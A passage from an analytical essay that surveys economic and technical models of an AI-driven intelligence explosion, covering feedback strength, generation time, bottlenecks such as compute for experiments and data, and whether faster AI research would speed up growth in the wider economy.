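The equation for *r* treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately made the researchers better. In practice, a company has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the *generation time*, and shows that it changes what the condition means.

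Suppose that each round takes three months and adds the square of the current level to that level. Starting from 1, the level is 2 after three months, then 6, then 42, and 1,806 after a year. It grows very fast but always stays finite, whereas the continuous equation with the same numbers reaches infinity after three months. To reach infinity by any given date, the process would need to complete infinitely many rounds before then, so the rounds would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough to fit. Ord finds that a bigger gain per round cannot make up for rounds that stay long.

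The rounds could become shorter. In Forethought's example, a company uses a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency to train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. If each training run is shorter than the last, the need to train new systems would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. Ord agrees that automation would cut the generation time considerably, but only up to a point. Some loops, such as rewriting the instructions and tools around a model, take seconds, but they improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research and would soon stop producing gains without changes to the model itself.

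Ord thinks one likely course is for growth to accelerate while machines take over and the rounds get shorter, continue at a very high but steady percentage rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and level off as the remaining improvements run out. In that case, a forecast based on an *r* above 1 would be right about the acceleration but wrong about how it ends. Ord suggests requiring the leading developers to report their generation times, which would be useful alongside the missing data on research effort.

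Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also builds a delay into the loop and derives a threshold similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. An improvement in AI makes later research more productive, but only part of that gain survives testing, review and training to reach the next system. For the process to sustain itself, that part has to outweigh the added difficulty of further research. If the gain is twice the added difficulty but only 40 per cent of it gets through, the reproduction number is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the effect of each improvement dies away over successive rounds. Better review could raise the number above 1 without any change in the AI.

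The speed of progress is a poor indicator of whether AI research has crossed the threshold. In Burtsev's simplest model, a larger budget speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, so a rich company can advance very fast while the number is below 1. Progress may also look ordinary just after research crosses the threshold, because the delay limits how fast an initial advantage can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and two rounds a year, the advantage can grow to at most 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times its initial size in a year. The self-amplification can also be temporary, ending when research within one approach becomes too hard and returning if someone finds a better one.

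Companies also learn from one another. If three companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.2 from each of its two rivals through published papers, shared tools and departing staff, the number for the group is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1. Burtsev shows that an industry can amplify its own progress in this way even if no company in it could do so alone. A calculation based on one company's figures, such as the one for Anthropic, might therefore miss an acceleration across the industry. How much the companies gain from one another is unknown, and increasing secrecy would reduce it.

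### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

Many writers expected machines to leave human intelligence far behind, which may seem odd given how close the estimates of *r* are to 1. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that they assumed much more growth than they had evidence for. He is responding to I. J. Good and two philosophers who developed Good's argument, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he disputes the claim that they would then go far beyond it.

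An intelligence explosion is supposed to produce a very large increase in intelligence. Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad holds that claims of growth on this scale are initially implausible, so their advocates need strong evidence. Showing that such growth is physically possible, or that a few considerations point towards it, isn't enough.

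This demand is reasonable, but how much it matters depends on the claim. Thorstad disputes the claim that growth will continue across many orders of magnitude. Compressing three years of progress into a few months requires far less growth, and might be possible even with an *r* below 1. He sets aside some weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration.

Thorstad's next argument is the familiar one that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60 per cent more on farm research in 1991 than in 1971, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Research on computer chips followed the same pattern, and Thorstad sees no reason why AI research should be different.

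The feedback can still accelerate even if all of that is true. Thorstad says his claim concerns what a *fixed* amount of research yields. In the loop, the amount of research grows with each success, and *r* measures whether it grows faster than the difficulty does. Chip research, for example, became far less productive, yet its *r* was about 5. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore counts against Good's word "unquestionably", but it rules out an explosion only if it also shows that *r* is below 1.

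Thorstad has a stronger objection when he questions how long rapid growth would last. He gives the example of world population, which stopped growing hyperbolically. Forethought concedes that *r* must eventually fall to zero, since there is some limit to what a fixed number of chips can do, but sees no reason why that limit should be just above the human level. People are presumably only the first species intelligent enough to do science, so greater intelligence should be possible. Training the first fully automated AI researchers will also probably take far more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

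That is a good argument that there is room for improvement, but it doesn't show that *r* will stay above 1 until that room is used up. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell about 700-fold in seven years, which is fewer than ten doublings of efficiency. At an *r* of 1.2, progress becomes ten times as fast only after twenty doublings, so a forecast of that speedup has to extend the measured trend to more than twice its length, and into years when nobody is adding chips.

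Good, Chalmers and Bostrom had in mind machines that become more intelligent, but the models count gains in efficiency. A thousandfold gain in software efficiency would let the same chips run a thousand times as many AI researchers, each no cleverer than before. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", and notes that an intelligence explosion itself has yet to be modelled. He regards the efficiency models as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would where that brought larger gains. A rough conversion based on the 6.5 points in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues makes a thousandfold gain worth about 45 points on the Epoch index, nearly three times the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8. This assumes that the line stays straight that far beyond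 any system tested so far.

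## What could slow or stop the feedback

Even with *r* above 1, progress may not accelerate if AI researchers all have to wait for a person's decision, a free chip or a finished training run, because doubling their number may then produce far less than double the research. Inputs like these are called *bottlenecks* because more of the other inputs cannot replace them.

### Tasks that resist automation

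By Amdahl's law, if machines do 90 per cent of the work of research instantly and people do the rest at the same speed as before, research as a whole goes at most ten times faster. The limit rises to twenty times if people still do 5 per cent of the work, and to a hundred if they do 1 per cent. Automating the last few tasks raises the limit most, since going from 98 to 99 per cent automation doubles it, while going from 50 to 51 per cent hardly changes it.

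For a whole company, the tenfold figure also assumes that people can change jobs. If machines take over the work of 90 of its 100 staff, the company gets ten times as much done only if all 90 move to the remaining tasks. If the remaining task is choosing research questions, and only the other ten people are good at it, the company may complete barely more worthwhile projects than before.

The speedup from a tenfold rise in research effort also fades unless effort keeps growing. For example, if *r* and λ are both 1, software efficiency doubled every six months before automation, and a company's staff and chips have stopped growing, the first doubling after automation takes 26 days. But people still have to do the last tenth of the work, so better software no longer adds to research effort, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The fifth takes fourteen months, and all five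 together take about 27 months, only slightly less than the 30 months they would have taken at the old pace.

Better models could take over the remaining tasks, but nobody can say when. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, yet rarely solve complex debugging problems. Such unevenness is not new. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of automated research, describes an experiment in which 758 consultants using an AI model did much better on tasks within its abilities, but worse on a similarly difficult task outside them. The review also warns that almost every weakness it lists comes from a model that developers have since replaced. Today's failures therefore show the current bottleneck but are poor evidence that it will last.

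### Computing power for experiments

An AI researcher can propose a better training method in seconds, but it usually has to train a model with that method to find out whether it works. Experiments already take up most of the computing power that developers spend on research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing went into the final training of models it released. If the number of chips stayed fixed, millions of AI researchers would have to share them for their experiments and also run on some of them.

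How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula from economics, the production function with *constant elasticity of substitution*:

research effort = [γ × *K*^ρ + (1 − γ) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here *K* is computing power for experiments, *L* is the number of researchers (human or AI), and γ (gamma) is the weight given to computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are *substitutes*, like butter and margarine, if σ is above 1, and *complements*, like left and right shoes, if it is below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1 − γ).

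The table shows how research effort changes when the number of researchers rises but computing power for experiments stays the same. Both inputs have equal weight.

| σ | 10 times as many researchers | 1,000 times as many | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | no gain | no gain |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 8.3 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | no limit |
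| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | no limit |

When σ is above 1, progress can keep accelerating if *r* is above 1, as in the simple model. When σ is exactly 1, *r* has to exceed 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is 2 with the weights in the table. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill put computing power's share at about two thirds, so *r* would have to exceed 3, and all their estimates of *r* for AI software are lower than that. When σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling, and progress could keep accelerating only if φ were above 1. A constant team of human researchers could then set off an explosion by itself, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

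A ceiling on research effort does not always rule out an intelligence explosion. If σ is 0.8, adding researchers could still increase research effort up to sixteenfold, compared with only twofold if σ is 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. As computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, these companies bought far more of it per employee. They would have kept the same mix if they needed the two in fixed proportions. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, so computing power and researchers look like good substitutes.

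But the leading models also grew over those years, and realistic experiments on larger models cost more. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation, replacing raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than pay, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they could not replace experiments with people. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

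The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year, although the second version is supposed to measure how companies respond to the price of those experiments. The estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing went into final training runs implies a very different ratio, though it may count different things as research. The headcounts also include product and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job adverts and similar sources.

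One check favours the second version, though both could be wrong. If raw computing power were the right measure, adding the size of the training runs to the calculation should not change σ, but it changes it greatly. Even a precise estimate of σ might not hold for millions of AI researchers, because it would come from years when these companies had at most a few thousand staff.

Those who think the limit is weak reply that AI researchers could get more out of their experiments by designing them more carefully, abandoning hopeless ideas earlier, or testing an idea on a small model and predicting how it would work on a large one. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their formula and show that a one-off improvement of this kind does not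 change the condition for an explosion. To change it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. More efficient training methods would not help either, because they improve the largest models as much as they improve the experiments.

Ho and Whitfill argue that we would now learn more from real experiments than from further modelling. A company could give its researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare what they discover. If those with small budgets discovered almost as much as the others, computing power would be a weak bottleneck. Researchers could also train models of many sizes to see whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. But a test at the largest scale needs as much computing power as a leading model, which few organisations have. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions, such as using AI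 agents in place of human teams. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### Software gains that depend on scale

Chips may limit the feedback in another way, because some of the best software improvements pay off fully only in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that software made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computing power it then needed to perform as well. Most improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could explain less than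 a hundredfold gain at small scale.

Most of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues varied the size of the training runs. The LSTM, the design that the Transformer replaced, needed about 8 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If this trend holds up to the training budgets of 2023, switching to Transformers reduces the computing power needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of its training data adds a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for about ten of the nearly twelve doublings in efficiency that the researchers can explain.

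The factor of 352 is a long extrapolation, since the largest Transformer in the study had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. But the two changes still accounted for most of the explained progress when the difference in trends was made 25 per cent larger or smaller.

If the advantage of modern designs grows with scale, measured software efficiency can rise without any new discovery. Suppose a company trains ever larger models of the same modern design. Its models would become 63 per cent more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but would not improve when compared with an ordinary Transformer. This kind of progress stops when the training runs stop growing.

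It also means that past estimates of *r* are too high for a world with fixed chips. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of about 1 assumes that software efficiency triples each year. Gundlach and colleagues find that it grows about 2.1-fold a year, which lowers *r* to roughly 0.7, and part of that growth comes from bigger training runs.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which

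capability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* the computing power used for training. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* from 100 to a million adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

In a less extreme case, the stock of chips would be fixed but discoveries would still be possible. Today's training runs are already large, so a new design as good as the Transformer could bring a big gain immediately. Finding it might be harder, because an improvement that works best at large scale can look modest or even harmful in a small test. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that companies found methods suited to huge training runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. With fixed chips, AI researchers could look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic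 laboratories already do, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

### Data

Some of what looks like better software may be better training data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of it is, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers this possible. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han tested design and data separately, upgrading a model's design from GPT-2 to the much later OLMo-2 and its training text from a small 2019 collection to a large, carefully filtered one from 2025. Under what they call the naive interpretation of their result, most progress between 2019 and 2024 came from better data. Gundlach and colleagues, who did no data experiments of their own, cite evidence that most older web collections differ in training efficiency by no more than a factor of three.

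The source of past progress matters because better filtering of existing text seems to be a one-time gain. Text is also limited, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a projection that training will use up all public human writing between 2026 and 2032.

AI can produce new training material in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as programming and mathematics. The same is true of much AI research, because each experiment leaves a record of what someone tried and how well it worked. A shortage of data for AI research is therefore largely a shortage of chips to run experiments. Millidge also sees signs that real algorithmic advances, including new model designs and training methods, have begun to contribute more.

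Other work is harder for AI to learn using only a computer. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. This is plausible for AI research, which produces much of its own data. A lack of data could still leave AI much better at improving AI than at other kinds of work.

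### The time needed to train each model

Training time is part of what Ord calls the generation time, the length of each round of improvement. If a full training run takes three months, a company can complete at most four rounds a year. To fit three years of ordinary progress into one year, each round would have to produce nine months' worth. That is a large gain for one round, but the length of training doesn't rule it out.

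Companies do not have to train each new model from scratch. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months the gains came entirely from further training of that model.

With a fixed number of chips, however, shortening runs uses up part of each efficiency gain. Extra researchers cannot speed up a run that has already started, and some discoveries depend on the results of earlier ones. The Jones equation leaves out these delays, so with enough researchers it would predict almost any amount of progress in five minutes, which Ho and Whitfill rightly consider implausible.

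### Easy gains and uneven gains

AI agents can already improve leading software without help, but their improvements tend to dry up quickly. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but cannot reach the top of the tree. If *h* is the share of apples within the robot's reach, then

share of apples left = *h* × e^(−*H* − *M*) + (1 − *h*) × e^(−*H*),

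where *H* and *M* measure how much picking the humans and machines have done. Machine effort appears only in the first term. If *h* is 0.4, the robots clear the low branches quickly, but 60 per cent of the apples stay on the tree however long they work. People are slower at first but eventually overtake them. This is why two agents are not worth two people, even if one agent is worth one person.

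In this model, each new generation of AI makes the discoveries that have just come within reach. Progress jumps and then returns to its old rate, while the usual models predict a lasting acceleration. The jumps might be hard to see in practice, because companies release new AI systems often and human discoveries open up new areas for agents to search.

The evidence from early 2026 fits this picture. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on the training of a small language model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together made training about 11 per cent faster. In the NanoGPT contest, volunteers have cut the training time of a small model from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Two improvements from AI systems each saved about 1 per cent, while Muon, a training method developed by human researchers, saved 21 per cent and has since been used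 on far larger models. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that the gains agents could find in March 2026 were equivalent to between a week and a month of professional work.

Later agents can probably find improvements that earlier ones could not. The feedback depends on how many improvements lie just beyond each generation's ability. If there are plenty at every level of difficulty, each generation's discoveries could increase the next generation's ability by more than the previous increase, and progress would accelerate. If there is a gap at some level, agents would stall until people found a way past it. The low-hanging fruit model cannot predict where a stall will come, because it defines a low-hanging improvement simply as one that an agent can find.

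Progress may also stall because AI improves only some components, which is why Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts. If AI repeatedly doubles the efficiency of one of two processes that initially use equal resources, the first doubling raises overall efficiency by 33 per cent, the second by 20, the third by 11 and the fourth by 6. Some components also have a natural limit. For example, a program that runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can become only twice as fast. A new spurt could start if AI learned to improve the other components.

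### Which limits would matter most

A limit can prevent an intelligence explosion only if it keeps research effort or its results from rising much. A shortage of computing power for experiments would do this if σ were about 0.5 or lower. The same would happen if machines never learned to do a large share of research tasks, or if software gains depended almost entirely on bigger training runs. Machines have been taking over research tasks quickly, so the two limits that involve chips are more likely to prevent an explosion. The evidence for both is weak, since one rests on 27 observations with a guessed input and the other on experiments with very small models.

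The time needed to collect data and train new models would mostly delay an intelligence explosion. Each round of improvement would take longer but wouldn't necessarily achieve less, so the explosion might build up over years instead of months.

The other limits would make an explosion brief. Progress could be very fast for a while and then slow down if easy gains ran out, if AI improved only some components, or if people still had to do the last tenth of the work. A σ of 0.8 would have a similar effect. Such a spurt could still bring several years' progress in a few months.

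Limits that involve chips would be strictest if the supply of chips stopped growing. The world's stock of AI chips now grows about 3.3-fold a year, so even under a hard limit of this kind, AI progress would continue, tied to the pace of chip production.

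## From faster AI to faster technology in general

An intelligence explosion would begin inside a few companies, and outsiders would first notice it as cheaper and more capable AI. It would speed up medicine, energy and manufacturing only if the new systems were also good at work other than AI research, and if a shortage of thinking was the main constraint on those fields. A laboratory waiting for a machine part, or for patients to join a trial, would gain much less from a million extra researchers.

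Economists usually ask whether world output would then undergo *explosive growth*, meaning growth about ten times as fast as today's. A common benchmark is 30 per cent a year. At that rate output doubles every 2.6 years, compared with every 23 years at 3 per cent. Knowledge could advance quickly without explosive growth, for example if most new discoveries were theorems.

### Narrow and broad abilities

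AI is unusually well suited to AI research because a computer can often check the answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while the economy hardly changed.

Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if enough of each algorithmic gain reaches them. Suppose the feedback loop in AI research has a strength of 1.2, where anything above 1 means that algorithms accelerate, and that each 1 per cent improvement in algorithms makes further improvements 0.3 per cent less useful outside AI research. The combined strength for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Because this is below 1, they keep improving but at a falling percentage rate, even while algorithms accelerate. A shortage of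 data could cause this loss of usefulness outside AI research, since computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems but have much less data to learn from in other practical work.

Cunningham and colleagues call their clean division a strong simplification. They find it plausible that a narrow acceleration would cover most tasks whose answers are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming. That would affect the real economy, though very unevenly, and some of the progress might eventually spill over into other work.

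So far AI's effects on the wider economy are small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. Company accounts leave out part of the benefit, because people value chatbots at considerably more than the developers earn from them.

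### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect much larger effects. They think AI will probably produce as much technological progress in less than ten years as the world made in the past hundred. If the century after 1925 had gone that fast, people would have walked on the moon in 1929, and the first atomic bomb would have exploded about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

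MacAskill and Moorhouse start from *AI research effort*, which they measure by the number of human researchers needed to make the same contribution. The cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost around $0.04. The stock of chips for running models has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let AI research effort grow 25-fold a year, even if the models became no smarter. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. Since a 25-fold rise is an increase of 2,400 per cent, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster.

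Growth at that speed makes little difference at first, while AI contributes almost nothing to research, but it makes a great deal of difference within a couple of years. If AI did a thousandth as much research as people do, it would do 2.5 per cent as much after one year, 63 per cent after two and nearly sixteen times as much after three. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to match human research effort within two decades and think it could happen well within one.

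They also consider what would happen if the trends slowed down. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI research has no self-sustaining feedback. Each year, algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient and the stock of chips for running AI doubles. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year for a decade after it matches human effort, about ten-million-fold in total. In the aggressive scenario, with feedback, it keeps growing 25-fold a year.

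Ten million times the research effort would bring far less than ten million times the progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work and ideas become harder to find. Adjusting for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that achieving a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over those ten years, which means slightly less than doubling every year. Their conservative scenario yields more than three hundred years of progress.

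The Jones equation makes it possible to check how much this depends on the size of the discount. Suppose technology had been advancing steadily while research effort grew by 4 per cent a year, and effort then rose by a factor *R* over ten years. The decade would bring *T* years of progress at the old pace, where

1.04^(λ × *T*) = 1 + (0.39 ÷ ln *R*) × (*R*^λ − 1).

The exponent φ, which measures how past discoveries affect new ones, has dropped out because it affects both the old pace and the new one. The exponent λ remains, and it falls as researchers duplicate more of one another's work.

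| λ | Rise in effort needed for a century in a decade | Progress in the decade if effort rises ten-million-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 850-fold | about 320 years |
| 0.75 | about 2,600-fold | about 280 years |
| 0.5 | about 25,000-fold | about 220 years |
| 0.25 | about 30-million-fold | about 90 years |

Published values of λ range from about 0.10 to 0.85, and the conservative scenario still produces a century's worth of technological progress for most of those values. The estimate is therefore fairly robust to diminishing returns, as long as research consists only of thinking.

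The argument is much less robust when research also depends on experiments. To allow for experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, which growth in AI research effort would still exceed a thousand times over in their conservative scenario. (Their text puts growth in this scenario at ten-billion-fold, but their table puts it at ten-million-fold.) The allowance is a guess, and it may be wrong to use a fixed multiple. If thinking and experiments are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 and equal weights, even ten million times as many researchers would at most double research effort without more experiments.

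### Why a few tasks can hold back an economy

The same problem applies to the whole economy. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) builds its analysis on Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet still needs four players, as it did in 1800, while a factory needs far fewer workers for the same output. As manufactured goods get cheaper, a growing share of spending goes to things that, like the quartet, still take about as much labor as before. Growth may therefore depend more on what is essential and hard to improve than on what the economy does well.

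AI would continue this pattern if people still had to do some of the essential work. Automated tasks would become cheap, their share of the economy would shrink, and further improvements in them would matter less and less. For example, if software makes up 2 per cent of the economy and σ is 0.5, unlimited free software would make the economy only about 2 per cent richer.

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the remaining human tasks weak links. Computers invert matrices at enormous speed, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that economic growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a commentary on the published essay, points out that Jones expects AI capabilities to keep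 growing very rapidly. He thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but he expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate from American data that the productivity of machines at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. Over thirty years, a 3-point gap makes a machine about 2.4 times as productive relative to a person as it was at the start. Automation therefore raises growth mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the two economists, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary. If they are roughly right, decades of steady automation have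 coincided with steady growth, and AI would have to take over tasks much faster than earlier machines did to speed growth up.

The weak-link argument assumes that people keep some essential tasks. If machines could do all or nearly all of them, the ceiling would disappear or become very high.

### When growth becomes explosive

Fully automating production would have the most reliable effect. Trammell and Korinek, who review the economic models, find that it would dramatically raise growth under a wide range of assumptions, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research as well would speed up this change, but automating research alone might not cause it. The rough calculation based on Kremer's model suggested the same.

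*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), another review, explains why full automation is so powerful in these models. Doubling both workers and machines about doubles output if ideas stay the same. But more workers also find more ideas, so output eventually more than doubles. If AI could replace workers, extra output would once again lead to more workers, and growth would accelerate. The review calls this a relatively strong argument because models of the same type also explain slow growth before industrialization and steady growth since.

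Full automation may be a long way off, which makes partial automation more interesting. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which progress in one field helps research in others, as when better chips help software research and better software helps chip designers. Higher output also pays for more research in every field. Growth in the model becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

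A two-field example shows how the condition works. Suppose that when software is 1 per cent better, software research adds 0.8 per cent more each year than it otherwise would, and that the same is true of chips. Both numbers are below 1, so growth in each field would slow down if it were on its own. Now suppose that 1 per cent better software also raises progress in chips by 0.4 per cent, and 1 per cent better chips raise progress in software by 0.1 per cent. The combined strength is

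0.8 + √(0.4 × 0.1) = 1.

That is exactly the threshold, and a slightly stronger link in either direction would make growth explosive. If either link were zero, the square root would be zero, however strong the other was. For example, AI might greatly advance medicine, but medicine would strengthen the loop only if it helped AI or the wider economy in return. With more fields, the square root generalizes to the dominant eigenvalue of a matrix that lists the effect of every field on every other. Growth is explosive if this eigenvalue is above 1.

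Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. When they automated all software research and only 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors, the model reached a singularity, where simulated output becomes infinite, within six years.

The result depends on what happens at the bottlenecks. If the share of tasks automated in other sectors stayed at 5 per cent and Amdahl's law applied, even infinitely fast machines would speed up work there by only about 5 per cent. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their conclusion, provided that machines take over further tasks fast enough. They therefore agree with Jones on much of the mechanism but disagree about how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks, which no growth model can settle. In their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they also say that the boost to other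 technology depends on people deploying AI throughout the economy.

The economic links could matter even if software feedback is too weak by itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the software loop has about 0.56 of the strength it needs. In the fuller version of their model, revenue from AI would have to contribute at least another 0.44, by paying for chips and data, for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They note that this link can operate through a single company's revenue, long before AI shows up in national output. But AI companies currently get most of their budgets from investors rather than sales, so a change in market sentiment could weaken the link.

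Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that three feedback loops would sustain an acceleration: about 50 per cent for software alone, about 65 per cent for better chip technology, and about 80 per cent for the production of more chips. These odds are judgements, but they show that a person can doubt a software-only explosion and still expect a slower one that depends on factories.

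MacAskill and Moorhouse extend the idea to industry as a whole. In what they call an *industrial explosion*, robots would extract materials, assemble more robots and build the power plants and factories that those robots need. Machines have never multiplied this way, because people always had to do part of the work. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the general-purpose robots of the time to an extremely drunk person. They expect better AI to solve much of the problem of controlling robots, and mass production to lower the cost. They cite solar panels as a precedent. The price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, a price cut of about 27 per cent for each doubling of capacity. People would have to build the first capable robots, so this explosion would start gradually.

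### The case for slow spread

In most of these models, new ideas come into use as soon as they are discovered. In practice, a new drug or engine has to be tested, approved, manufactured and sold, and extra thinking cannot always speed up these steps. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, using AI to design the drug faster does not shorten the trial. An engineer who needs the results of one test to plan the next cannot run both at once.

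The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that AI will spread slowly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They still consider AI important, and compare it to electricity and the internet. They distinguish three stages: progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Different things limit the speed of each stage, and they expect the full economic effects to take decades. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged buildings and work around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow adoption wherever mistakes are dangerous, because organisations need evidence that a system is reliable, and some of that evidence comes only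 from careful use.

This argument is compatible with very rapid progress in AI itself. A hospital may take years to change its procedures whether the available model is slightly or vastly better than last year's.

MacAskill and Moorhouse had answered part of this a month earlier. They argue that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest. Even if medicine made no progress, the world might still see a century of progress in a decade if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology advanced enough. They also expect abundant thinking to change how people do experiments. It would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to choosing the most informative experiments and analysing the results. Simulations could replace some experiments, researchers would find new results in old data, and funding would shift to whatever was scarce.

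The point about averages is the weaker of the two. It works for counting discoveries, but their value depends on how they combine. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of the past century's achievements includes penicillin, jet aircraft, nuclear power and high-yield crops, all of which had to be made and tested in the physical world. Most of the money for the first atomic bombs went into building and running the plants that produced the uranium and plutonium. A decade that brought a century's progress in mathematics but very little in medicine would be remarkable, but would feel quite different from the compressed twentieth century in their example.

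The point about better experiments is stronger, because nobody knows how wasteful present methods are. An AI system that had read everything and could spend the equivalent of centuries planning might need far fewer trials. It would still need some, and a patient's body would not respond to treatment any faster.

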